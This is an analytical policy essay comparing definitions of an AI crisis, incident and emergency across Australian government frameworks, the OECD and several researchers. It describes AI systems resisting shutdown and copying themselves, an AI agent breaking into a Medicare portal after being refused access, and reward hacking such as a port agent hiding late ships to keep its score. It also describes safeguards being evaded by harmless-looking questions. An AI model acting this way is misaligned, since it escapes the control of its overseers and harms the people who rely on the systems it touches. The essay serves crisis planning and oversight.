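# Defining an AI crisis: when a frontier AI system's involvement becomes a threat to public safety or national security

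## What incident, emergency and crisis mean

An AI crisis is, roughly, a dangerous situation in which an AI system plays a part and which a government cannot handle through its ordinary routines. Governments have begun to plan for such situations but have not agreed on where one starts. This is a practical problem for the official who takes the first call. If hospital computers are failing in three cities and an AI system seems to be involved, that official must decide whether this is a routine incident that the hospitals and their suppliers can sort out, or a crisis that a minister should hear about immediately.

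Planners worry most about frontier AI systems, meaning those that run on one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and book flights, so its developer cannot list in advance every use people will find for it or every way it could go wrong. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may be unremarkable now.

### What depends on the label

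Australia is a useful case because its arrangements are public and detailed. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework* (2024) assigns each kind of hazard a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) counts 14 such hazards. Cyclones and pandemics fall under separate hazards, and space weather has its own entry, but AI does not have one.

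So the officials in the hospital example first have to decide how to classify the event. If they class it as a cyber incident, the minister for cyber security leads and the National Office of Cyber Security coordinates, using a national cyber response plan. If they class it as a public health crisis, the health minister leads and the Chief Medical Officer coordinates. If they decide that no existing plan fits, it becomes a "novel or ambiguous hazard", a category with no national plan, and goes by default to the National Emergency Management Agency until the government agrees on someone better placed.

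The department also considers scale, using four tiers of coordination. The Prime Minister leads at the highest tier, which is for extreme to catastrophic events, unless he or she hands the lead to another minister. The Prime Minister can also advise the Governor-General to declare a national emergency. A declaration lasts up to three months at a time and makes clear which statutory powers ministers have for the event.

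How soon people hear about a crisis can change how much damage it does. In May 2017 WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks files and demands payment), infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. According to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, some British hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. Chatham House also argues that framing determines whether people see an event as an isolated failure or as a threat that calls for exceptional measures. Once leaders present an event as a crisis, the public will accept a wider range of policies, and authority is temporarily concentrated in fewer hands. These effects make the term useful, but they are also a reason to be careful about who gets to use it.

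Australia has not settled the matter for AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 commits the government to handling AI incidents within the existing framework. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) warns that without a dedicated plan, officials would fall back on cyber arrangements poorly suited to an AI crisis. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* argues that AI incidents do not clearly fit any hazard on the list. Agency roles also overlap. The Department of Home Affairs leads national security policy on AI, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, part of the National AI Plan. Yet an AI event that fitted no category would go first to the emergency management agency.

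### What crisis researchers mean by the word

Scholars of international politics objected to loose use of the word "crisis" long before it was applied to AI. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, Hermann (1969) noted that the US Secretary of State had counted 47 international political crises between 1961 and mid-1966. Hermann wrote that many analysts never defined the term and that its "indiscriminate use" hurt the field. If the term covers every important problem, people cannot use what they learn from one crisis to handle the next.

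Hermann set out two stricter ways to define a crisis. An analyst can look at the system of states and define a crisis as any situation that abruptly changes one of the basic variables holding the system together. His example is one superpower suddenly losing its ability to deter the other. Or the analyst can ask how the situation appears to the people who have to decide. Hermann reasoned that they act on their own reading of events, so an explanation of their decisions has to start from that reading.

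Hermann's best-known definition of a crisis comes from the decision-makers' view. It has three marks: a threat to high-priority goals, little time to respond, and surprise. The encyclopedia article *Crisis Management* (2014) arranges these as the three dimensions of a cube. Ordinary decision-making, with nothing central at stake, plenty of time and no surprise, is in one corner, and the full crisis is in the opposite corner. Mixed cases fall in between. Suppose a developer warns a government for months that its next model could help intruders break into a power grid, and intruders then use the model to do that. The threat is grave and the time short, but the case lacks Hermann's third mark because nobody can claim surprise.

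Some evidence suggests that surprise, the missing mark, affects how governments behave. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Hermann and Dayton (2014) examined 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions and managed the crisis. (This is Margaret Hermann; Charles Hermann wrote the 1969 chapter.) Because the finding concerns conduct once a threat has arrived, it is a good reason to record how surprised people were, but a weaker reason for not calling a predicted event a crisis.

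*The Crisis Approach* (Boin and 't Hart, 2007) uses a later definition, from Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart (1989). Policymakers face a crisis when they see a grave threat to a system's structure or its "fundamental values and norms" and must make vital decisions about it under time pressure and great uncertainty. This definition roughly keeps Hermann's conditions of threat and urgency but replaces surprise with uncertainty. Uncertainty is an easier condition to meet, because people can foresee an event in outline and still not know, when it happens, how far it has spread or what will stop it.

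WannaCry shows the difference between the two definitions. Chatham House calls the attack "unprecedented but not unexpected". The attackers used a known software weakness, and the fix turned out to be fairly simple. Read strictly, Hermann's definition might not cover it, depending on whose surprise counts. The attack clearly fits the 1989 definition, because hospitals were cancelling operations and managers did not know whether they would get their files back.

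The change from surprise to uncertainty seems right for AI. Researchers and companies have described many of the possible dangers in print, so somebody will have predicted almost any AI crisis. But officials will lack knowledge of the particular event, such as which system is involved, whether a person is directing it, and whether it is still running somewhere else.

Some scholars also dispute that a crisis must involve time pressure. Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard have proposed the idea of a creeping crisis, a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that builds up over a long period. Smaller events give warning of it, but attention comes and goes, and the authorities do too little. Charles Hermann would have excluded such cases, at least under his systemic definition. He accepted that a slow drift in exchange rates may transform the relations between countries,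 but argued that no single step is abrupt and that "not all significant changes are crises."

Both sides have a point. If "crisis" covers every slow deterioration, it goes back to meaning "important problem", which was Hermann's original complaint. But an official who waits for a deadline before using the word may find that the easier remedies are no longer available. Suppose that hospitals, ports and banks come to depend on one AI model over five years, while small failures pile up. No single day looks like a crisis, but when the model fails everywhere, the government has far fewer choices than it had in the second year. It probably makes sense to treat the build-up as a danger in its own right, and to reserve "crisis" for the point when decisions can no longer wait.

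Another problem with the research definitions, and a harder one to fix, is that both the 1989 definition and Hermann's decision-making approach tie a crisis to what policymakers perceive. Under these definitions, an AI system copying itself onto outside servers is not yet a crisis if no official knows about it. That is acceptable for historians, who want to explain why leaders acted as they did, but not for an emergency plan, because a large part of its purpose is to make officials notice such events.

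### A working government definition

The Australian department needed a definition that officials could apply in practice. It counts an event as a crisis if the national government has to respond at once and "outside business-as-usual arrangements" to manage acute consequences and limit further harm. Those consequences may be "potential or realised", so an event can be a crisis before anyone has been harmed. An update in September 2025 made only minor administrative changes, and the department's current web text keeps the same definition.

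Under this definition, whether an event is a crisis depends on the response it needs and hardly at all on its cause. The department adds that a crisis may be "natural, human-induced or technology-caused", which rules out very little. This is useful for AI because it can take weeks to establish what part a system played in an event, and the government need not wait for that answer before calling the event a crisis. If the hospital failures are more than the usual arrangements can manage, they are a crisis, whether the cause is an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself in pursuit of a task), a criminal gang or a bad software update.

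Defining a crisis by the response it needs is somewhat circular. Officials must know what response an event needs before they can call it a crisis, and in the first hours that is what they are arguing about. The department's list of triggers for crisis coordination also leaves room for more political judgement, because it includes "community expectations of national leadership" as well as "an event meeting the definition".

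Whether an event meets the definition also depends on the government's capacity. An event that overwhelms a small state with no AI specialists may be routine for a large one, and if Australia someday trains teams to shut down runaway AI agents, doing so will become business as usual. That dependence seems sensible for deciding whom to call, but it makes the definition useless for counting AI crises across countries or decades, because the same event would count in one country or decade and not in another.

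The department does not intend the framework for crises that governments manage mainly through policy, and it names financial and economic crises among these. Even a frightening market crash set off by AI trading systems would probably be the responsibility of the treasury and the central bank.

### The OECD's terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, instead started with the AI system and the harm. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote its draft definitions in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws.

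An AI incident, in their terms, is an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems lead to at least one of four kinds of harm. The harm can come from a system's development, its use or a malfunction, and the link can be indirect. A serious AI incident is defined the same way, but with a higher threshold for each kind of harm.

| What suffers | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
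|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people | Death of a person, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Serious violation or serious breach |
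| Property, communities, the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

An AI disaster is a serious AI incident that disrupts how a community or society functions and may strain or overwhelm its ability to cope unaided. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses count as hazards because they could have caused harm but didn't. A serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

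Perset and Aranda define an AI incident broadly. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and health includes mental health. A company that trains a model on copyrighted material may already have caused an incident before it releases anything. Because the term covers everything from a copyright dispute to a mass poisoning, an official who hears it has almost no idea how worried to be. In the higher category, disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and *irreversible*, so a ten-day blackout that engineers then repair would not meet that criterion. It could still qualify if people died or businesses suffered serious losses. Each country may decide for itself what counts as serious.

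The OECD's terms do not include crisis or emergency. The nearest is disaster, which depends on whether a society can cope, much as the Australian test depends on whether the response needed is outside the ordinary. But a disaster requires harm that has already happened. Australia now uses both sets of terms. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Related frameworks for AI* gives government bodies a definition of an AI incident much like the OECD's and lets them add circumstances of their own, while the crisis framework applies a separate test.

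"Emergency" has the loosest meaning of the four words. It usually means a situation that calls for urgent action to protect life, property or essential services, often under an existing plan. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses it for time-sensitive threats to national security, such as a foreign power's theft of a powerful model or an AI system's escape from human control. Most people would call those crises. In Australian law, a declared national emergency is near the top of the scale, far more severe than an emergency in the ordinary sense. Anyone comparing plans from different countries has to check how each one uses the word.

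### One fault, four words

Suppose a regional water company lets an AI agent run its pumps. The agent misreads a sensor and shuts down a pumping station, and 4,000 homes lose water for three hours until an engineer restarts the pumps by hand. This is an AI incident because a system malfunctioned and disrupted critical infrastructure. If the engineer had caught the command in time, it would have been a near miss, which counts as a hazard. In either case, the company documents the event and the supplier looks for the fault.

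Now suppose that the pumps won't restart, and a hospital on the same line has six hours of water left. This is an emergency. People have to act at once, but they know what to do because the company's plan for burst mains works just as well here. The company sends tankers to the hospital, and the duty manager can take charge without involving the national government.

Suppose instead that the agent has also ruined the chemical treatment, and 300,000 people go without safe water for two weeks. Some die, and the region needs outside help to cope. In the OECD's terms this is an AI disaster. By the second week, though, everyone may know the cause and the remedy. The hard decisions are then over, although people are still suffering, and the remaining work is to flush pipes and deliver bottled water. Boin and 't Hart draw a similar contrast from medicine, where the crisis is the phase of an illness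 in which the patient may still live or die, while "disaster" suggests that the outcome is already fixed.

The first night's failure, when 4,000 homes lost water and the pumps were running again by morning, could also be the start of a crisis. In this version, sixty other water companies use the same agent. By breakfast five of them report the same shutdown, and nobody knows whether the cause is a fault, an intruder or last week's update. The government could order all the companies to switch the agent off, but many no longer employ enough people to run their pumps by hand, so the order might leave millions without water. Waiting might do the same. Ministers must decide before demand peaks in the evening, and they have no plan for choosing between these risks. Although nobody has fallen ill, the country is already in a crisis under the Australian definition, while under the OECD's definitions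 the morning has produced six AI incidents and a serious AI hazard.

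## The definitions of an AI crisis that have been proposed

Neither the Australian framework, which defines a crisis, nor the OECD, which defines AI incidents, defines an AI crisis. A few writers have tried to combine the two concepts. The shortest attempt is by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, in a February 2026 article calling for an Australian AI crisis plan. It appeared in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Open Forum reprinted it under a different title, so the argument about Australia's hazard list is also theirs. Both work for Good Ancestors, a charity that recommends policies to address Australia's biggest risks, and Sadler used to work on disaster planning.

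They count an event as an AI crisis if a system at the frontier "is involved in a threat to public safety or national security". They give three kinds of case:

- Misuse, where people use advanced AI to carry out widespread cyberattacks or to help develop biological weapons.
- Loss of human control, where AI systems spread inflammatory content by themselves, manipulate financial markets, or copy themselves while resisting shutdown.
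- Unforeseen incidents, such as a new kind of weakness in widely used AI agents, or unexpected interactions that cascade from one connected system to another.

Grundy and Sadler want the definition so that officials will stop sending such events to the cyber team by default. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. An AI system that coaches somebody through making a biological weapon affects none of these. Their other example, a model that evades its operator and copies itself, is less convincing. Unless the model paid for server space, it would probably have to break into other people's computers, and the cyber team would then have good reason to respond.

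### The four conditions, and two cases that break them

The definition has four conditions. There must be a frontier system, it must be involved, there must be a threat, and the threat must be to public safety or national security.

"Threat" is the most useful word in the definition because officials can act on a threat before anyone is hurt. Grundy and Sadler cite China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes gaps in that plan. China's emergency framework has four phases (prevent, warn, respond and recover), and concrete mechanisms for AI emergencies were still under development for the first two, when officials have only a threat to act on.

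The condition about public safety or national security fits the examples less well. An AI system that manipulates financial markets could ruin thousands of people without injuring any of them. This harm would count as a crisis only if officials treated the economy as part of national security.

The definition leaves out severity, urgency and any strain on routine arrangements. Grundy and Sadler probably took these for granted, since all their examples are grave and they cite with approval Chinese guidelines that grade AI incidents by severity. They also want their plan to operate within the Australian framework, which already has a test for a crisis. So it may be fairer to read their definition as a way for officials to decide whether an event they have already judged to be a crisis is an AI crisis.

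Even read that way, the definition includes cases that it shouldn't. Suppose a gang buys ransomware from another gang and locks a hospital's patient records. One member asks a leading chatbot to fix the grammar in the ransom note. A frontier system is now involved in a threat to public safety, so this counts as an AI crisis under the definition, but the gang would have sent the note anyway. Grundy and Sadler suggest that an AI crisis plan should cover steps such as restricting access to a model, rolling back an AI service, or coordinating with the companies that supply computing power, but none of these would unlock the hospital's records.

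A severity condition would solve the problem if the victim were a single dental practice, but it doesn't when the victim is a hospital, because that attack is severe. The problem comes from the word "involved", which covers everything from planning an attack to correcting the spelling in text used for it.

The definition also leaves out cases that it should probably include. Suppose a man downloads a three-year-old open-weight model that is far behind the best. Anyone can run such a model because its developer has published the weights (the numbers learned in training). The model finds the mistake in his plan to poison a food supply, and 900 people fall ill, 60 die, and he is still free. This is not an AI crisis under the definition, because the model is no longer at the frontier.

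Someone could defend that result because the response would mostly involve medical care, detective work and a food recall, and the developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied. But those reasons apply equally if the man uses an open-weight model published last week that is one of the best in the world, and the definition includes that case. In both cases, officials would urgently want an AI specialist to tell them what help the man had received and whether anyone else with a copy of the model could get the same help.

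### Chatham House: a crisis that governments cannot ignore

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House research paper, that the United States and China will not accept binding limits on AI while each is trying to get ahead. They argue that perhaps only a crisis would make the consequences of doing nothing too serious to ignore, and compare this with the Chernobyl disaster, which led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms.

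Wilkinson and colleagues explain what they mean by an AI crisis mostly through scenarios. Cascading AI failures might freeze financial markets, or autonomous weapons might cross a red line and provoke a deadly response. A model might also fail in a way that shows people had much less control over it than they thought. Wilkinson and colleagues call such moments "damaging, high-visibility" and expect them to shorten the time for decisions and weaken the vetoes that block agreement.

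They sort the possible causes using the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Malicious use includes a coup that combines automated propaganda, faked videos of national leaders and cyberattacks on the state. Malfunction includes a weapon that picks the wrong target and starts a war. Systemic risk comes from society's dependence on AI. If the main providers all failed at once, banks, hospitals and food distribution could fail too.

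This list overlaps a good deal with Grundy and Sadler's, but the boundaries differ. A single event can easily fall under two headings, as when a criminal exploits an unforeseen weakness in an AI agent. According to the forum post *the need for crisis preparedness as an arm of ai governance*, a third list, from the policy organisation The Future Society, separates failures of safety and reliability, breaches of security and privacy, and malicious use. Such lists help planners decide which specialists to have on call, but they don't help an official decide whether an event is serious enough to alert a minister.

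Unlike The Strategist's definition, the Chatham House account does not require a frontier system. Software that runs an energy grid or aims a weapon may be much narrower than a leading chatbot, but its failure could still cause one of these crises. The poisoning would also fit fairly easily, as malicious use with severe and very public consequences. The ransom note would not, because people would learn nothing about AI from a hospital attack that happened to include a well-written note.

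Visibility is a more doubtful condition. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a model that can break into military networks, and only the developer and two intelligence agencies know. The threat to national security would be extremely serious, but there would be no public event and no pressure for a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues require visibility because they are writing about political change, which a secret theft is unlikely to cause, but an emergency plan still needs to cover such a theft.

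Political change cannot be part of the definition either, because nobody could then tell whether an event was a crisis until the diplomatic response was over. COVID-19 was undoubtedly a crisis, yet Wilkinson and colleagues use it as a cautionary tale because the global response was so disjointed. It seems best to treat the opening for new agreements as a possible result of a crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues do recommend that governments set "pre-defined trigger conditions" for their emergency decision-making powers, which would give officials firmer guidance than a set of scenarios.

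### Truby: an emergency too big for one country

Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, sets a much higher threshold in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*. He wants the United Nations to coordinate the response to the worst AI events. His model is the International Health Regulations, under which the World Health Organisation can declare a global health emergency.

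Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI. The event must risk severe harm across borders and exceed any single country's ability to cope. Parts of this definition closely resemble the OECD's definition of an AI disaster. The main differences are that Truby's definition requires only a risk of harm and measures the strain against a country's resources, while the OECD's measures it against those of a community or society.

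Unusually, Truby also says the definition must cover events where people only suspect that AI is involved, or where AI is one of several plausible causes. He reasons that an AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that investigators might never establish what part AI had played.

That is sensible, but it could cover a great many incidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. If the same thing happened today, somebody would soon ask whether an AI system had written the update, and the outage might qualify as an AI emergency until engineers had ruled AI out. Truby recognizes this problem and wants governments to agree on criteria for when a suspicion is credible, though he does not propose any. A false alarm would do little harm if it led only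 to a phone call to the developers, but much more if it led governments to slow down AI services that other hospitals were relying on.

The requirement of cross-border harm has the opposite effect. The 60 deaths from poisoned food would not be an AI emergency if they all happened in one country that could manage the outbreak itself, and neither would the hospital attack. The phrase "any single country" is also unclear. It could mean the country in trouble, in which case a small island state might reach the threshold quickly, or every country, including the richest, in which case almost nothing would reach it. Truby says that most incidents will never reach the threshold, which is probably appropriate for deciding when to call in the United Nations. But a national government that used his definition would leave itself unprepared for disasters at home.

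The word "malfunction" may also cause trouble, because engineers could disagree about whether an AI system is malfunctioning if it resists shutdown while efficiently pursuing the goal it learned in training. Truby discussed the danger of such systems in a later article for TIME. According to the Centre for International Law, NUS, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he argues there for clear warning signs, crisis triggers and shutdown measures under a UN-backed framework.

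### Ortega: an event that proves the developer wrong

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to spare officials and companies from guessing how bad an event might become. He defines an incident, which is less serious than a crisis, but his test is the most exact of the four.

Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The argument starts with a broad claim, for example that the system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims support it by stating which kinds of people the system cannot help with which kinds of attack. The evidence for these claims usually comes from tests. In one kind, novices look for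 weaknesses in software, some with the AI system and some without. If the two groups do equally well, the system has given no uplift (an increase in a person's chance of succeeding), which gives the claim some support.

An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. Ortega's example is a developer that has claimed its system cannot meaningfully help a technical person without cyber expertise carry out a man-in-the-middle attack on critical infrastructure. In such an attack, the intruder secretly gets between two machines and reads or changes their messages. After release, the developer discovers that the system is guiding somebody through this kind of attack on an electricity substation. The claim is false, so the developer has to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the attack never causes a power cut.

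Ortega compares this with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead" to serious harm. If a developer's staff realise that someone is about to use their system to strengthen a flood of junk traffic aimed at a water treatment plant, they may not know whether that could plausibly threaten national security, especially if nobody on duty knows anything about water plants. A developer that has already written its case will have done much of this thinking in advance. Ortega points out that nuclear operators work in a similar way. In 2024 a utility in Connecticut reported that a plant's secondary containment had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

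The approach works well for the ransom note. No sensible developer would claim that its chatbot cannot correct the grammar in one, so the incident does not weaken the case. The poisoning is harder to classify. The model may have been at the frontier when its developer released it, and a claim made then would still be false now. But Ortega leaves open how the rules would apply to open-weight models, and whoever published the weights might never learn how people used them.

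Ortega acknowledges other gaps, including that developers have a reason to claim as little as possible, since fewer claims mean fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, including one that the list of risks is complete. This would close the loophole but bring back some of the guesswork. An employee would have to decide whether an event weakens the claim of "no unacceptable cyber risk", which is not much easier than deciding what could plausibly lead to harm.

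Ortega also doesn't settle how much a claim must weaken before the developer must report it. Suppose a developer's own test found that 5 in 100 novices succeeded at a task without the AI system and 6 in 100 with it. A year later, outside researchers repeat the test and find 5 and 9. That weakens the claim a little, and on a literal reading the developer has 24 hours to report it. The agency might want to know, but if it gets hundreds of such reports a month, it may miss the one about the substation.

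In early 2025, Ortega judged that the AI systems then available to the public did not pose much danger. A developer could argue in its case that its system was too weak to help an attacker. With a more capable system, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards stop people from getting that help. A published way around those safeguards would then be an incident, even if nobody had used it. The proposal covers only public systems. Ortega says developers could also write cases for systems they use internally, but as the proposal stands, a model that escaped during testing would have no case for the escape to weaken.

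### Where the definitions really disagree

| Definition | Frontier system? | Link to AI | Has harm happened? | Severity or scale | Beyond ordinary arrangements? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Strategist: crisis | Yes | Any involvement | Not necessarily | No minimum | No such condition |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: crisis | No | Malicious use, malfunction or dependence | Yes, in most of the scenarios | Damaging and highly visible | Implied |
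| Truby: emergency | No | Cause, or suspected cause | Not necessarily | Severe, and across borders | Yes, more than one country can handle |
| Ortega: incident | Yes | The event weakens a claim about the system | Not necessarily | No minimum for the event, but the claim must concern national security | No such condition |

None of the four definitions requires time pressure, although crisis researchers have usually treated it as essential. Wilkinson and colleagues say a crisis brings time pressure, and Ortega's 24-hour deadline applies to reporting.

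Some of the differences are only in wording. Truby writes "emergency" where the others write "crisis", and he uses both words for the same events. Grundy and Sadler introduce their examples of a crisis as "incidents". The OECD would class much of what Ortega calls an incident as a hazard, because it has caused no harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists inconsistent and unclear definitions of "AI incidents" among its main findings. Inconsistent terms make it harder to combine reports from several countries, but a good glossary would fix most of the problem.

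Other differences arise because the definitions serve different purposes. A company would use Ortega's to decide when to contact the government, while a government would use Grundy and Sadler's to decide which plan to follow and Truby's to decide when to contact the United Nations. One event could meet all three definitions in a day. Truby's definition leaves out national disasters, but this isn't a flaw as long as another definition covers them.

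The disagreements about the frontier and about the link to AI are harder to resolve. Suppose an AI agent shuts down a large country's power grid for two days, and the agent runs on a model that was among the best three years ago. Wilkinson and colleagues would call this an AI crisis, but it isn't one under The Strategist's definition. If investigators only suspect the agent, Truby's approach would let governments treat AI as the cause from the first hour, provided the blackout was severe enough and had spread to neighbouring countries. Grundy and Sadler's wording doesn't specify whether suspicion is enough. Officials who used different definitions would call different people that night, even if they had a glossary of the terms.

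## How an AI crisis differs from an ordinary technology failure

Governments already have plans for technology that goes wrong. Grundy and Sadler argue in The Strategist that these plans would not work as well for AI systems, because some of the worst things an AI system might do fall outside the definition of a cyber incident. If officials sent those cases to the cyber team anyway, the team would call the wrong people and use the wrong measures, so officials need to define an AI crisis as a category of its own.

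The point about the definition holds up well, but the one about the cyber team is weaker, at least for the AI incidents Australia has had.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify damage to computers and data by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. A hospital's records are confidential if only the people entitled to read them can do so. They have integrity if they are correct and nobody has changed them without permission, and they are available if doctors can open them when needed. Ransomware takes away availability, while a thief who copies the records damages only confidentiality. An intruder who secretly changes patients' blood types damages integrity, and this kind of damage may be the most dangerous because doctors still trust the records.

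Australia's crisis framework defines a cyber incident broadly under these headings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet counts an "unwanted or unexpected" event if it could affect one of them, even if there is no attacker and no damage has happened yet.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows how broad the framework's definition of a cyber incident is. CrowdStrike's security software runs on the computers of many large organisations, and the company sent them a faulty configuration file that made the software read memory it should not have. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file in less than an hour and a half, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Nobody had attacked anything, and Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator said that day that there was no information to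 suggest a cyber security incident. That was true in the everyday sense of the term, but the outage met the framework's definition because it made millions of computers unavailable.

No AI system had misbehaved either, so neither the scale of a technology failure nor the number of hospitals it reaches can make it an AI crisis.

### When every computer is working

Suppose a man asks a leading AI model a series of chemistry questions over several weeks. Each one looks like something a student might ask, so the developer's safeguards let them through, and the answers give him the steps he was missing to make a poison gas. Nobody steals or alters any data, the service stays up, and the man looks like an ordinary customer in the developer's records.

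This case best supports Grundy and Sadler, because the model did what its developer built it to do and was still used to cause harm. If the man used a trick to switch off the safeguards, the model's integrity plausibly failed, since he made the system behave in a way its owner had forbidden. It is hard to argue that its integrity failed if he simply asked.

But an event that isn't a cyber incident may still fit another category on Australia's list. If the man wants to intimidate the public for a political cause, this is a terrorist incident, and the Commonwealth Counter-Terrorism Coordinator leads. If he has a private grudge and releases the gas, it could be a public health crisis, because that category includes incidents with hazardous materials. Police and doctors are the right people to deal with a poisoner, though they would need someone who could get his conversations from the developer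 quickly. They would not need the cyber team, and an official who read the definition of a cyber incident would have no reason to call it. Grundy and Sadler's argument depends on officials not reading that definition very closely, which may well happen in a real emergency.

A harder case comes from a project at Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave as assistant minister for technology, Charlton described a city where every business uses AI agents that deal with one another. He said the agents could cause something like a traffic jam in which every driver obeys the rules, with no single organisation at fault or able to see the whole system.

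Suppose the AI purchasing agents of forty hospitals pick up a rumour of a saline shortage and all place large orders. The suppliers' agents start rationing, the hospitals' agents order more, and by evening some wards have no saline. Every order is genuine and every computer is running normally. For a hazard that is not on the list, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet chooses a lead agency based on where the consequences mainly fall, so the health department would probably lead the response. Its doctors could decide which patients get the remaining saline, but they wouldn't know how to stop several hundred agents from ordering more.

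### When an agent breaks in

In the best-documented Australian case, from June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

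Reading non-public files damages confidentiality, and writing a file to someone else's server damages integrity, if only slightly, so the Medicare breach was a cyber incident by Australia's own definition. So was the break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly described the Medicare breach as a "new kind of cyber incident", though not a hack or attack, according to *Cyber Security* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm HSF Kramer. The Deputy Prime Minister, Richard Marles, said more bluntly that the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal refused it access, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

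Grundy and Sadler's claim that AI incidents don't fit the cyber pattern is therefore too broad. There is more support for their worry about what the cyber routine leads people to do. OpenAI reported the breach in September by emailing a public address for tips about security weaknesses. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email a day and a half later and, after the weekend, began checking that the weakness was real. That is a sensible response to a stranger's tip, but OpenAI's own agent had exploited this weakness, and the company could have told them what else the agent had been doing. Nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the AI Safety Institute heard about the breach.

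A separate category might not have shortened those nine days, since the email would have gone to the same inbox. Services Australia seems to have lacked an instruction to escalate any message of this kind immediately, which a government could quickly add to a cyber plan.

The Medicare agent behaved badly, but it was working on a task that a person had given it. An agent can also pursue a goal that nobody set. Charlton's example was a boat-racing game from 2016, in which OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI system with points. The system learned to drive in circles and hit targets, which earned more points than finishing the race, so it never finished.

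Suppose an AI agent that schedules ships at a port has learned in training to keep its punctuality score high, and it discovers that it can do this by leaving late ships out of the queue. Three fuel tankers sit offshore for a week while the port's figures look excellent. A cyber team could fairly call this a failure of integrity, because the queue is false. But if the team follows its usual routine, it will search for an intruder and find none, because the agent had permission to edit the queue. If the team restores the correct queue from a backup, the agent will remove the tankers again. These measures fail even though the cyber definition fits, so a better definition would not solve the problem. The port needs someone to investigate what the agent was rewarded for in training.

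### When a widely used model goes down

Good Ancestors, the charity where Grundy and Sadler work, describes another kind of failure in its December 2025 submission, *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure*. In this hypothetical scenario, saboteurs disable the cooling and power at a data centre in Tasmania in midsummer. The servers overheat, and within hours a leading AI model is unavailable. Millions of people lose a tool they use at work, and hospital diagnostic software and bank fraud detection stop working because both were built on the model.

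The model has not malfunctioned or been misused, and the harm is that the service is unavailable. This is much closer to the CrowdStrike outage than to the poisoner or port cases, and a cyber plan or an ordinary plan for power outages would cover most of the response. Good Ancestors identifies a legal obstacle. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act (SOCI Act) covers data centres that "wholly or primarily" serve governments or other critical infrastructure. A data centre with a general customer base falls outside the Act, so ministers could give directions to the hospitals and banks but not to the data centre. Parliament could close that gap without deciding whether AI incidents are a separate hazard.

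If a model stays down for weeks, it may matter that AI models aren't interchangeable in the way that sources of electricity are. A bank that loses power can run on a generator, but a hospital that moves its diagnostic software to a different AI model can't assume that the new model will read scans the same way. Somebody has to check it before doctors rely on it. An AI specialist would be useful for that, but the event would still be mainly an outage.

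### The case against a separate category

Many emergency planners would object on principle to a separate category for AI crises. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet says its framework takes an "all-hazards approach", which means preparing one set of arrangements for many kinds of emergency. The reasoning is that people need much the same help whatever went wrong. A hospital without power needs generators, fuel and somewhere to send its patients, whether the cause is a cyclone, a saboteur or a malfunctioning AI agent. Shared arrangements also let officials start work before anyone knows the cause. Each extra plan adds another leader, so officials may take longer to work out who is in charge.

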